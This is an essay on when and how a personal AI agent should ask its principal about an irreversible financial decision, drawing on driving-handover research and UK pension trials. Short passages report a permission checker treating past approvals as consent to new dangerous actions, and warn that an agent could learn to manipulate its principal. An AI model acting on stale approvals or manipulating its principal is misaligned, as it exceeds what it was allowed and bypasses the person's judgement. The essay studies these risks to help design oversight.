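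The program should act when acting has a higher expected utility than not acting. This is the case when the probability that the user wants the action is above *a* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the utility lost by acting when the user did not want it, and *b* is the utility lost by failing to act when they did.

Invented numbers can illustrate how reversibility affects the threshold. Opening an unwanted calendar is a slight nuisance, so let *a* be 0.2. Failing to open a wanted one leaves the user to do the work by hand, so let *b* be 0.6. The threshold is then 0.2 / 0.8, and the program should act if it is at least 25% sure the user wants the calendar. Buying an unwanted annuity is a disaster, so let *a* be 1, while waiting a week to buy a wanted one does little harm, so let *b* be 0.05. The agent would then have to be more than 95% sure the user wants the annuity before buying it.

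LookOut asked its users what they wanted when it was less confident. That made sense because they knew whether they wanted to see their calendars. After long delegation, a person's answer may be less reliable than the agent's own guess.

### What an unprepared answer is worth

The calculation below extends Horvitz's approach to a principal who may answer badly. It is an illustration, not an established formula:

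value of asking = *p·q·L* − (1 − *p*)·*h·M* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent's choice is wrong, *q* is the chance that the principal corrects a wrong choice, and *L* is the loss that the correction avoids. *h* is the chance that the principal overrides a right choice, and *M* is the resulting loss. *c* is the loss from asking, including the principal's time.

Suppose a British saver's agent has a 10% chance of being wrong about a retirement product, and a wrong choice in either direction costs £20,000. The saver could answer straight away or after a briefing, which costs more but makes him better at judging the agent's choice.

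| | Unprepared | Briefed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of correcting a wrong choice (*q*) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Chance of overriding a right choice (*h*) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Expected gain from corrections | £600 | £1,600 |
| Expected loss from mistaken overrides | £900 | £180 |
| Cost of asking (*c*) | £200 | £500 |
| Value of asking | −£500 | +£920 |

The unprepared saver seldom overrides a right choice, but the agent is right nine times out of ten, so those overrides do more harm than his corrections do good. Raising the stakes increases the harm. If £200,000 depended on the choice, asking him unprepared would be worth −£3,200, while asking him after a briefing would be worth £13,700. An agent therefore hasn't done its duty just by asking about anything important.

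He may be unlikely to catch an error for social reasons as well as through ignorance. In aviation, an "authority gradient" is a gap in experience or rank so wide that it hinders communication, as when a junior pilot keeps quiet about a senior pilot's mistake. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents may be similarly reluctant to challenge whoever instructs them. A principal who has watched an agent get things right for twelve years could also keep quiet when he suspects it is wrong.

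Better agents weaken the case for asking. If the agent were wrong only 2% of the time, and nothing else changed, asking even the briefed saver would be worth −£376. Asking breaks even at an error rate of about 4%. On these terms, as agents improve, the people who would let a capable agent decide will eventually be right about most decisions.

But the calculation treats the principal only as a way of catching errors and gives no weight to the right to decide. Any sum of money added for that right would be arbitrary, and the gains from a good enough agent would eventually exceed it. It seems better to treat the right as a limit on when the calculation applies. For decisions that belong to the principal, the agent has to ask, and can choose only how well to prepare the principal. In the saver's case, the briefing improves the result by £1,420 after subtracting its extra £300 cost. The agent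 should use the full calculation to decide whether to ask only when the principal has genuinely left the matter to it.

The calculation also assumes that a choice can be wrong regardless of what the principal thinks of it. That is true of buying an overpriced annuity, but much less so of choosing between income and legacy. Averages also don't show the risk of ruin, since losing £20,000 matters far more to someone with £30,000 than to someone with £300,000. And if the agent estimates *p* itself and is overconfident, it will ask too seldom. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models are prone to overconfidence even when they have the facts wrong.

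### Why asking about everything fails

Asking the principal about every action adds no safety if the principal approves everything. Such a principal never corrects or overrides the agent, so both *q* and *h* are zero and each question only adds a burden.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accept 93% of its permission prompts. At that rate, users have little reason to expect that the next prompt will be one to refuse, which encourages approval fatigue. The figure does not prove that users are inattentive, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

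Many users stop answering approval prompts. Anthropic's February 2026 study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent by watching it and stepping in when necessary.

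That is plausible, though the interruptions are weak evidence of careful supervision. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the rise in automatic approval may reflect people changing a default they had never liked. Programmers can also often watch the agent as it works and restore an earlier version of a file, whereas the woman can't interrupt a transfer she doesn't know about.

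Another problem arises when an agent or its safety system treats past approvals as permission for something new. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that an automatic permission checker had let through. In most cases, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent to the new action. After twelve years, the woman's agent will have thousands of approvals it could misread in this way. She may have agreed to a fund switch in 2029 and a new insurer in 2033, but neither approval authorises the agent to commit her savings for life in 2039.

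Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' permission requests and then surveyed 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, since people may have been tired when they gave them. They also want permission systems to distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what its user intended, and refusing one action from rejecting a whole approach. A personal agent could apply this by recording what each approval covered and when it expires. If the woman turned down one annuity because the insurer looked shaky, the agent should not record that she dislikes annuities.

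The principal might instead be able to write general rules at the start. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) studied posts by users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can edit files and send messages from its owner's computer. The posts raised six groups of values, and for four of them users could set the relevant conditions before the agent began work. This suggests that advance rules can address many of users' concerns, at least for people who think to write them.

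Salerno and colleagues describe a more discouraging result from an experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. They either approved each action, had a model review actions automatically, or wrote rules about acceptable consequences. The self-written rules stopped fewer overreaching actions than either alternative, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when they came up. A principal's rules therefore need testing on concrete cases before anyone relies on them. The agent could show her ten imaginary situations, including the lapse of a guarantee, and ask whether it has understood her rules as she meant them.

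### Sharing out the principal's attention

Even well-chosen questions compete for a person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that direct their questions to one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent missing a piece of information can search old records for it, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't need it.

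One study found that no ranking based on each task alone can always put the questions in the best order. In one example, task A is urgent and there is a 75% chance that its answer is in the records, while task B is less urgent and the chance is only 10%. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can settle, they should answer B first and let A's agent search, because the search will probably succeed and leave them free for the third task. Across 864 simulated cases, a policy that took account of how pairs of tasks delay each other cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules.

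Wang, Liu and Wang also found that an agent with other useful work should sometimes ask sooner, since the person can answer while the agent keeps working. They therefore advise against judging an agent solely by how rarely it asks. Similarly, asking the woman about her wishes early could be better than asking late, because she could think about the question while the agent gathers quotes.

The model assumes that every human answer and every successful search is correct, so it is more useful for questions of fact than for questions of value. An agent can safely look up the excess on the woman's old insurance policy instead of asking her, but if it searches for her attitude to risk, it could find an outdated remark and wrongly treat the question as settled. The agents in the model also choose mainly between delay and interruption, whereas the woman's main risk is a bad decision.

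### Which decisions people want to keep

An agent could ask its principal which decisions to return. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Participants considered nine scenarios, each from a different area of life, and rated how much of the task an AI should do if it could do all of it. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health had the lowest average, at 1.51.

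Personal finance averaged 2.07, but people wanted the AI to do the whole task in 17.0% of cases and nothing in 18.7%, so no single default for personal finance would suit both groups.

Survey respondents' trust in the AI was strongly associated with how much they wanted to delegate, with each one-point rise in trust matching a rise of nearly half a point in desire to delegate, after controlling for other factors. How much they thought a task affected their long-term well-being or identity made no detectable difference. They may have wanted to keep the tasks they didn't trust an AI to do well, rather than those that mattered most to their identity. If so, a principal whose agent has performed well for twelve years might ask for almost no decisions back, not even those that depend mainly on her own values. But more than half of the respondents were under 35, and all judged hypothetical tasks,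 so this evidence is only suggestive.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted some AI involvement to describe how it should work. Only 8.8% of usable answers explicitly included a right to review, choose or overrule. The question did not mention oversight, so others may have taken it for granted. One person was happy for the AI to find and coordinate appointment times but wanted it to ask before confirming any.

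People in one experiment cared a great deal about whether an agent took the final step itself. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and rate, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted it to ask before acting. Emailing a professor scored 4.65, while checking which version of an assignment to submit scored 2.40, even though the researchers had designed the second task to have the highest stakes. The agent only identified the right file, so students could check its answer before doing anything, but it sent the email without showing it to them.

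Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", which users feel when an agent takes an action they would not have authorised, even if it carries the action out well. The email also had the lowest success rating, at 3.70 against at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so its quality may explain some of the discomfort. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of irreversibility from that of another person seeing the message. An annuity purchase is irreversible but largely private, so these results do not show how people would feel about an agent making one.

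One of the students had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have stopped for a review because they might have wanted to add or remove something. Similarly, the woman might say at 60, "buy me an annuity when I turn 67." The agent could reasonably take that as permission to gather quotes and start the paperwork, but it should return the decision to her before signing.

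## How much warning to give

An agent that stops before signing the annuity contract still has to decide how early to ask the woman for her decision. If it asks on the day the insurer's offer expires, she can approve or refuse but has hardly any time to think. No one has timed decisions like hers, but researchers have timed thousands of drivers taking back control of automated cars. Their work helps with planning a handover, even though the drivers had seconds to respond and she has months.

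### Taking back a car

In a conditionally automated car, the driver may read or watch a film but must take over when the system reaches its limits, for example when lane markings disappear or a crashed vehicle blocks the road. The car then issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a dashboard symbol. The time budget is how long the driver has to act after this warning.

The driver has to notice the signal, turn from the film to the road, understand the situation, and then steer or brake. Regaining steady control takes a while longer. Researchers usually measure only takeover time, the interval from the signal to the driver's first steering or braking.

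Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. They collected 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, but they ran from 0.69 seconds to 19.79 seconds. The slowest average came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown. The researchers also compared conditions within the same study:

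| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |
| A sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

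The last two rows are based on five studies or fewer. Age made no consistent difference. Studies left out drivers who never reacted, so the reported averages are too low.

Urgency had one of the largest effects on takeover time. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, a typical driver took 2.15 seconds to take over in a highly urgent situation and 3.43 seconds in one with little urgency. Drivers with more time used some of it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. Takeover time therefore reflects how long people choose to take as well as how long they need.

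### A fast response can be a bad one

In 1997, ice built up on the wings of Comair flight 3272 as it turned left towards Detroit, and the plane began to roll too far. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, describes how the autopilot steered right to compensate. The bank passed 25 degrees, the most the autopilot could command, but no alarm sounded. The pilots got their first warning at 45 degrees, when the autopilot switched itself off. They turned the controls the right way within a second, but the plane crashed.

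Drivers can also react quickly but badly. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues* describes a 2009 experiment by Merat and Jamson in which drivers responded to the handover signal immediately but braked less effectively than when driving manually, because they were less aware of the situation.

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied 37 experienced drivers in a simulator that switched off its automation on a motorway. The drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control, overcorrected their steering for a while, and needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car. More than half of the recovery came after the first response, so timing only that response would have missed it.

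In Merat and colleagues' experiment, drivers steered better when the automation switched off every six minutes than when it switched off because they had looked away from the road for ten seconds. They concluded that people regain control better when they expect the handover. That is plausible, but the unexpected handovers also came when drivers were not paying attention, which could explain the difference just as well.

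Other demands on the driver matter too. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers, who had seven seconds to take over each time. Drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster, but how well they took over depended more on their spare capacity, meaning how far their ability exceeded what the task demanded. Both measures relied partly on ratings drivers gave afterwards, which may have been higher when they had just done well. Still, the result suggests that an agent shouldn't start the annuity handover in the month the woman moves house.

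### Why an average budget is too short

Most of these experiments involved emergencies. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long drivers take in a routine handover, such as leaving a motorway. They told 26 drivers to take over only when they felt it was safe. The median time was 4.57 seconds for drivers who had nothing else to do and 6.06 seconds for those who had been reading a magazine. The slowest takeover lasted 25.75 seconds, more than five times the median for drivers with nothing else to do. It came from a driver who had not been reading, so a system that gave extra time only to readers would not have allowed this driver enough.

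A few very slow people can also make an average misleading. Suppose ten principals need 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9, 14 and 23 weeks to reach a considered decision. The average is eight weeks, but budgeting that long would leave three of them short of time. Fourteen weeks would be enough for nine, and the tenth would need a different arrangement.

After reviewing 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, recommend adapting the budget to the driver and the situation:

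time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer covers errors in the prediction and gives the driver time to act without rushing. In the studies used to estimate it, the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds and the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds, so most of the recommended budget was buffer.

They also propose that results improve as the budget grows but worsen once it is unnecessarily long, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The evidence that overly long budgets worsen results is thin. The review lists eleven studies with recommended budgets, which range from 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of them, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one the researchers had tried, so those experiments could not show when a warning becomes too early. In another study from the review, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

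### From seconds to months

The driving figures in seconds and the findings about hands and pedals don't help with an annuity. Zhang and colleagues report that drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the wheel than to perceive and process the request to take over. The woman may need weeks to understand the contract but only a minute to sign it. She can also stop halfway through, sleep on it and ask her daughter, whereas a driver has to finish without a break.

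The stages do carry over. The woman has to notice the agent's message, find out what has happened to her money, understand her options and choose. She may also need time to become sure of her choice, much as drivers needed time to steady the car. If she says yes on Monday, the agent should not sign on Tuesday, because she may have doubts after talking to her daughter on Thursday.

Variation between people probably carries over as well, and it may be greater over months, because illness, grief or a long wait for a financial adviser can cause delays. But no one knows whether the slowest principals would take five or twenty times as long as the typical one.

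The case for rehearsal is more tentative. The second takeover was one second faster, but it came in the same experiment as the first, often in the same session, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the simulator. The woman could still use a practice annuity decision to learn where to find her documents and whom to ask for advice. Even if she chose no better afterwards, the agent would learn roughly how long she needs.

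### The British Steel pension transfers

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022) describes how thousands of British steelworkers had to make a large pension decision against a deadline in 2017. The scheme promised its members a guaranteed income in retirement, and most had little experience of making pension decisions or using a financial adviser. After the scheme's sponsor, Tata Steel UK, ran into financial difficulty, the pensions regulator approved the company's separation from the scheme in August. Members had until December to choose between a new scheme with smaller future increases and the Pension Protection Fund, which typically pays somewhat reduced benefits.

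About 44,000 members who had left the scheme but not yet drawn their pensions could also give up the guaranteed income for a lump sum in a private pension, provided they submitted the paperwork by February 2018. Of those eligible, 7,834 people, or about 18%, transferred a total of £2.8 billion. The average transfer was worth £365,000.

The law required anyone with a pension worth more than £30,000 to take advice before transferring, and 95% of those who transferred had taken it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates advisers, later estimated that the advice was unsuitable in 47% of cases and that its suitability was unclear in another 32%. Most advisers earned a fee only if the member transferred.

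In December 2017, the scheme's trustees and regulators jointly wrote to about 12,000 members who had asked for a transfer quotation, urging them to be careful. Only 2,054 transfers had gone through by January, so nearly three-quarters of the eventual total came later. The letter may have put some people off, since far fewer than 12,000 transferred. But it arrived in the month of the main deadline, when many members had already asked for advice.

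The industry's compensation scheme pays when an advice firm has failed. Among the claims it settled, the average loss was £82,600 and the largest was £489,000. Limits on compensation left members £18 million short. The average may not apply to everyone who transferred, because it covers only people who claimed against failed firms. According to the FCA's *Over £100m in redress offered to former British Steel pension scheme members*, 1,870 people eventually received offers totalling £106 million. The FCA estimates that another 1,744 had unsuitable advice but were owed nothing because they had not lost out financially.

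Changes in the market were a major reason for that. Firms based redress on the cost of buying an annuity similar to the lost pension, and Pensions Expert's *British Steel redress hit by falling annuity prices* explains that this cost had fallen. Someone could therefore make a decision based on bad advice and later turn out to have lost nothing. So a good financial result does not show that a handover gave the person enough time or help.

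### Was it the deadline or the advice?

The two are hard to separate because the members faced both at once. Across the wider market for such transfers, the FCA found 17% of recommendations unsuitable, a far smaller share than at British Steel. Advisers elsewhere could also charge only if a transfer went ahead, until the FCA largely banned the practice in October 2020, so this incentive probably does not explain the whole gap.

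The deadline may have made the advice worse. Advisers near the steelworks received a rush of requests, and many had little experience with large numbers of transfers. Members had less time to get a second opinion, and many distrusted Tata Steel and were reluctant to leave their savings in the company scheme. Two earlier reviews also found that the scheme had not given members adequate information and support.

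But a longer deadline would have done little for a steelworker whose adviser was paid only if the transfer went ahead. Good advice could often have been quick, because the FCA tells advisers to start by assuming that a transfer is unsuitable. The bad advice therefore looks like the more direct cause of the losses, although the deadline sent thousands of inexperienced people to unprepared advisers at once. The National Audit Office did not estimate how much each contributed.

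An AI agent could repeat either mistake. A year's warning would not protect the woman if the agent's developer earned a commission on annuities, and honest advice would be of limited use if it arrived the day before the deadline.

### Planning backwards

The agent should start from the last reversible date, which is the last day the principal can change the outcome without serious loss. This can fall years before the official deadline, as with the move into the fund with the heavy exit charge.

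Suppose an old guarantee entitles the woman to a better annuity rate, but only if the insurer receives her application by 30 September 2039. The agent could list the stages, estimate how long each would take a typical person and a slow one, and count back from that date. The durations below are invented.

| Stage | Typical time | Time allowed | Start by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the warning and reply | 1 week | 6 weeks | 21 January |
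| Catch up on her finances and the agent's past choices | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 4 March |
| Compare the options and take advice | 4 weeks | 10 weeks | 15 April |
| Work out what she wants | 3 weeks | 8 weeks | 24 June |
| Choose, then wait in case she changes her mind | 1 week | 2 weeks | 19 August |
| Complete the paperwork or carry out the fallback | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 September |

A typical person would need 13 weeks, so an agent planning for that person would send its first warning on 1 July. The slower schedule, which adds up the slow times for every stage, takes 36 weeks and starts in January. Few people are slow at every stage, but an illness could delay all of them, and starting early does little harm if she finishes in April.

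When planning the schedule, the agent should hold any cancellation period after she signs in reserve. It should also find out whether the deadline can move, since a month's extension from the insurer may help more than a better-worded warning.

A long schedule needs intermediate deadlines. Drivers took longer when they had more time, and the woman could easily put the decision off until August. If she hasn't replied by 4 March, the agent should treat the handover as late and try another way of reaching her. It might also mention the decision briefly a year or two ahead, without asking for anything, so that the January message doesn't surprise her.

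In autumn 2038, the agent could rehearse the decision with her by giving her a made-up annuity offer and asking her to work through it as if it were real, including finding an adviser and saying what she would choose. If she took five weeks to open the message, or the adviser had a three-month waiting list, the agent could send the first warning earlier. It should keep adjusting the schedule, since someone who responded quickly in October may be slower by March if she is caring for a sick husband.

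The fallback is what the agent does if no valid decision arrives in time, and it needs its own start date. In this schedule it starts on 2 September, because even a fallback such as applying to the insurer for more time could take weeks. The agent should tell the woman this date, and what it will do then, in the first warning. She can still decide after 2 September if the insurer can process her application in time, but the agent should no longer count on it.

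## Getting a disengaged principal to respond

The woman's agent can send its first warning on 21 January as planned and get no reply. She may take it for a routine notice, or mean to read it at the weekend and forget. Pension firms have had this problem with millions of customers, and some have let researchers test ways to solve it.

### Decades of inertia, then a choice

Since 2012 Britain has enrolled workers in workplace pensions automatically, so they save unless they opt out. *Is timing of the essence?* (Belton, Gilmore and colleagues, 2024) reports that 97% of memberships in workplace schemes that build up a pot of savings are in the scheme's default investment strategy. In 2022, about half of the adults paying into such a pension had little or no engagement with it. At retirement the same people have to choose between cash, an invested income and an annuity, and the inertia that built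 up their savings now works against them. A personal agent creates a similar habit of inaction, since people value it largely because it doesn't bother them.

Sweden has the best long-run record of this inertia. In 2000 it added individual investment accounts to the state pension, and savers could pick up to five funds from a list of 456 or leave their money in a default fund. Cronqvist, Thaler and Yu (2018), in *When Nudges Are Forever*, followed all 7.3 million savers until 2016. An advertising campaign urged the first savers to choose their own funds, and about two-thirds did. After the campaign shrank, the share of new savers who chose also fell, and by 2016 it was below 1%. Later joiners were also younger and more often immigrants, so advertising may not explain the whole fall. Most savers stayed with the option they started with, whether that was the default fund or funds they had chosen.

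In 2010 the government allowed the default fund to use up to 50% leverage. Leverage means borrowing to buy more shares, which makes a fund considerably riskier. Only about 300 savers in every million left (*The lasting impact of pension nudges*, 2018), even though a fund almost identical to the old default was available (Chicago Booth, *Why Policy Makers Should Nudge More*).

Misconduct prompted more people to act, but slowly. In January 2017 journalists reported self-serving deals at Allra, a company that managed the pension savings of 123,217 people. In the following week 1.4% of them sold. In March the company's auditor reported it to the authorities, and a month later 32% had left. *Financial fraud and individual investment behavior* (Hagen and Malisa, 2022) found that two-thirds of the affected savers did not move their money after the fraud came to light. Government information helped,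 but it was far from fully effective.

The records list trades but not the reasons for them, so the savers who stayed in the default fund may have been content with the extra risk or may never have heard of it. Staying also usually earned them more, since only 13% of Swedes who picked their own funds have beaten the default over the long term, according to European Pensions' *Just 13% of self-select savers in Sweden’s premium pension system outperform AP7*. The savers who stayed with Allra are less likely to have made an informed choice, because few people would knowingly leave their pension with a company accused of fraud.

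### Shorter letters and reminders

British pension firms have to write to customers before they retire. *Testing retirement communications* (Adams and Ernstsone, 2018) explains that the rules at the time required a "wake-up pack" about six months before the customer's intended retirement date and a reminder at least six weeks before it. Firms had usually set that date when the customer joined, often as a 60th or 65th birthday, so the pack could reach people who planned to work for years longer. One firm put its letter about Pension Wise, a free government service that explains the options to people over 50, inside a 69-page pack.

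The Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural research to public policy, tried replacing the pack with a "pension passport", a single side of A4 with the essential facts and a clear next step. *Improving engagement with pension decisions* (Glazebrook, Larkin and Costa, 2017) reports the results for 939 customers of the insurer Liverpool Victoria, about half of whom got the passport. Visits to the Pension Wise website rose from about 1% of customers to 10.9%, and calls from 5.2% to 8.7%. The team counted only people who used the web address or phone number printed in their own mailing. People with a single sheet may be more likely to type in the address, while people with a thick pack might just search for the service, so part of the gain may reflect how people reached the service rather than how many did.

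Gentler changes did little or backfired. Standard Life printed the Pension Wise letter on orange paper in about half of 15,767 packs. The website visit rate was 0.79% with orange paper and 0.56% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Royal London sent 2,324 packs, some with a personalised letter at the front instead of the usual one in the middle. The visit rate was 0.7% with the personalised letter, compared with 3.3% with the usual one, and Glazebrook and colleagues could not explain the drop.

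Over much the same period, Adams and Ernstsone ran two trials for the FCA. The first covered 3,028 customers of one firm. A control group got the normal pack, a second group got a covering letter with a coloured box about Pension Wise, and a third group got an extra page with space to note an appointment and a declaration to sign if they didn't want one. Neither addition had a detectable effect on how many customers used Pension Wise, contacted the firm or switched provider. The trial could have missed small effects, since for switching it could reliably detect only a difference of about five percentage points.

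The second trial covered 3,944 customers of another firm. The control group got only the pack, and three other groups also got a one-page reminder two to six weeks later.

| Reminder | Customers | Called Pension Wise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 991 | Not known |
| Basic facts about the service | 971 | 8.0% |
| The same, with a box for appointment details | 995 | 9.5% |
| The same, with a line saying an appointment was available | 987 | 12.2% |

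One added line seems to have helped, although the difference between the last two groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers could not track calls from the control group, so the trial does not show how much a reminder adds to the pack alone.

The reminders also made people ring their pension firm sooner. In the four weeks after the letter, 11.1% of those told about an available appointment rang, compared with 6.7% of the control group. Over the whole trial, which ran for at least nine months after the letter, about three-quarters of each group rang, so the letters mostly brought forward calls that people would have made anyway. That is disappointing for a regulator hoping to change behaviour, but it still helps an agent with a September deadline to get a reply in February instead of July.

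### Emails that looked like scams

Belton and colleagues first tested emails on panels of volunteers, giving 14,985 people a mock inbox with one message about pensions. The subject line "The future you will thank you for this" got about 74% of people to open the message, compared with 62% for a plain subject line. But none of the four redesigned emails got more people to click through to the information than the plain version, which had a click-through rate of 15%.

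The second experiment, which tested redesigned emails with bright colours, large buttons and messages based on behavioural research, went worse. Among people who saw the plain email, 81% correctly answered a question about the retirement decision they would face. The colourful versions cut that by 15 to 20 percentage points, and one lowered trust in the guidance service by 11 points. Several participants said the emails looked like spam or a scam. The researchers then put the same messages into a plainer layout and tested them on 3,993 new people. Two of the four messages did no worse than the original email.

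In a field trial, 82,117 customers of two pension firms, all aged 40 or over, got much the same email. Different groups got it around a milestone birthday, at New Year, after starting a new pension, after a rise in contributions, two years before retirement, or within two months of logging in to their account. A control group got it around the anniversary of joining.

Between 1.5% and 7% clicked, depending on age and timing. Only a recent log-in raised the click rate at both firms and in both age groups, by 1.3 percentage points among customers under 50 and 3.5 points among older ones. People who had recently logged in were probably more interested in their pensions to begin with. But they also clicked more than people who had logged in two to four months before the email, which suggests that timing mattered too, though it doesn't rule out prior interest as the explanation. Very few people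 went further than clicking. Among the over-50s, about 3 in every 10,000 recipients booked a Pension Wise appointment.

### Booking the appointment for the caller

In the most successful trial, pension firms arranged the guidance for customers when they rang about taking their money. Farghly, Milward and colleagues (2020), in *The Stronger Nudge*, analysed 4,135 such callers to three firms, excluding anyone who reported having had guidance or advice in the past year. They randomised call handlers to three groups and counted appointments over the six weeks after each call. The last column below is the booking rate multiplied by the share of bookings that people kept.

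| What the call handler did | Callers | Booked | Bookings kept | Attended, out of all callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned Pension Wise in the usual way | 1,825 | 3.1% | 89.5% | 2.8% |
| Offered to book an appointment | 1,175 | 13.5% | 80.9% | 10.9% |
| Offered to transfer the caller to Pension Wise to book | 1,135 | 14.1% | 76.7% | 10.8% |

Callers in the control group were also thinking about their pensions, and their handlers were supposed to mention the service, yet fewer than 3% attended. So good timing was not enough without someone to complete the next step. One saver told interviewers they might have written down a number and done nothing more if that was all they had been given. However, handlers in the other two groups also followed a persuasive script, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the booking from that of the wording.

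Even with this help, 89% of callers did not attend. The most common reason for declining was that they already knew enough. Handlers recorded this reason for 41% of those who declined a booking and 35% of those who declined a transfer. Interviews with 18 savers suggested that people who felt they knew most and people who felt they knew least were both likely to refuse. Some of those who felt they knew least thought they had only one option and so had nothing to discuss. A principal whose agent has always presented a single recommendation could easily think the same.

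Unlike these callers, about a fifth of customers in Adams and Ernstsone's first trial never called their firm during the study. People like them will be the hardest for an agent to reach.

### Take-up since the rule changed

Since June 2022 British firms have had to refer customers to Pension Wise in this more active way when they decide to take their savings. Take-up remains low. Customers accessed 961,575 pension plans for the first time in the year to March 2025, according to the FCA's *Retirement income market data 2024/25* (2025). *Fewer pension savers using regulated advice before accessing pots* (Jones, 2025) reports that 11% of these followed Pension Wise guidance and 31% followed regulated advice, so at least 58% followed neither. For plans that keep the money invested and pay out an income, the share with advice has fallen from 66% to 45% in six years. The FCA's *Regulatory Priorities*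 for pensions still includes better support for consumers.

These figures count plans, and someone cashing in a small plan may need little guidance. Half the callers in the Stronger Nudge trial had plans worth £21,000 or less. The 11% is not comparable with the trial's attendance rate, which was also 11%, because the trial excluded people who had recently had help.

None of the British trials measured whether people made better choices. Adams and Ernstsone came closest. They measured whether customers switched providers and found no change. Contact with an adviser can even harm people, as it did many British Steel pension members.

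### What an agent can take from this

The agent should do as much of the work as it can before the woman has to think. In its first message, it could ask her for one thing that is easier than the decision: "You need to decide by 30 September whether to turn most of your savings into an income for life. I've kept half an hour free on Tuesday 1 February to show you where your money is. Does that suit you?" It can add one line on what will happen if she never answers, and leave the quotes and tax tables for later.

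Unlike a pension firm, the agent probably hears from her every week. It can raise the matter when she opens the app to ask about a bill, since the FCA's email worked best with people who had just logged in. But she will be busy with the bill, and after twelve years of approving things she may well type "fine, just buy it". She can set a time then, but it is a bad moment to choose an annuity, so the agent should reply by offering the appointment again.

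The agent should count the appointments its principal keeps. In the Stronger Nudge trial, roughly a fifth of the appointments booked with a handler's help were not kept, and the researchers had worried from the start that people would accept out of politeness. An agent that manages someone's diary could also book appointments they never notice.

A message about an irreversible financial decision with a deadline looks like a scam. Colourful emails lowered people's trust, so the agent should write plainly. It should also contact the principal through its usual channel and let her check the message by opening the app herself instead of following a link.

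If she doesn't reply, sending the same message again will not help if her phone is broken or she has stopped reading notifications. The earlier schedule allowed her six weeks to respond, and the agent could use them like this:

| Date | What the agent does if she has not replied |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Sends the first message in the app |
| 22 to 31 January | Raises it whenever she starts a conversation |
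| 1 February | Rings her at the time it proposed |
| 11 February | Posts a one-page letter with a phone number |
| 4 March | Asks her trusted contact to get in touch with her |

None of these trials tested such a sequence, so the order and the gaps are guesses. Some evidence supports using the telephone, since customers who got Liverpool Victoria's usual pack were five times as likely to ring Pension Wise as to visit its website. If a call and a letter both fail, the agent should also consider that the principal may be ill or away, in which case a better-written message would not help.

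She names the trusted contact in advance, perhaps at a yearly review, and agrees what the agent may tell them. The agent could say that she has an important decision to make by a certain date and has not replied, without mentioning any sums. The contact's only job is to get her to answer. Her daughter is the obvious person to ask, but the daughter might inherit more if the money stays invested, so the agent should not invite her to help with the decision. Someone with no close family might name a friend or a solicitor.

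### When pressure becomes manipulation

Call handlers in the Stronger Nudge trial opened with "The next step in the process then is to get you booked in", although the guidance appointment was optional. The trial's designers wanted guidance to seem a normal part of taking a pension. Some handlers found parts of the script too "forceful" and softened them. Most callers declined anyway. Many people would accept a little pressure towards a free and impartial 45-minute conversation, but the same sentence would be manipulative if the next step were to buy an annuity.

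Persuasion becomes manipulation when it works by bypassing a person's judgement, for example by inventing a deadline or making the option to refuse hard to find. A personal agent is well placed to do this. It may know that the woman agrees to almost anything late in the evening, or that she dreads becoming a burden on her children, and it can try different wordings on her for years. Even without intending harm, an agent whose developer rewards it for getting replies may learn to send the messages that produce them, however little they help her. The subject line about "the future you" got more people to open an email but did not increase the number who acted on it.

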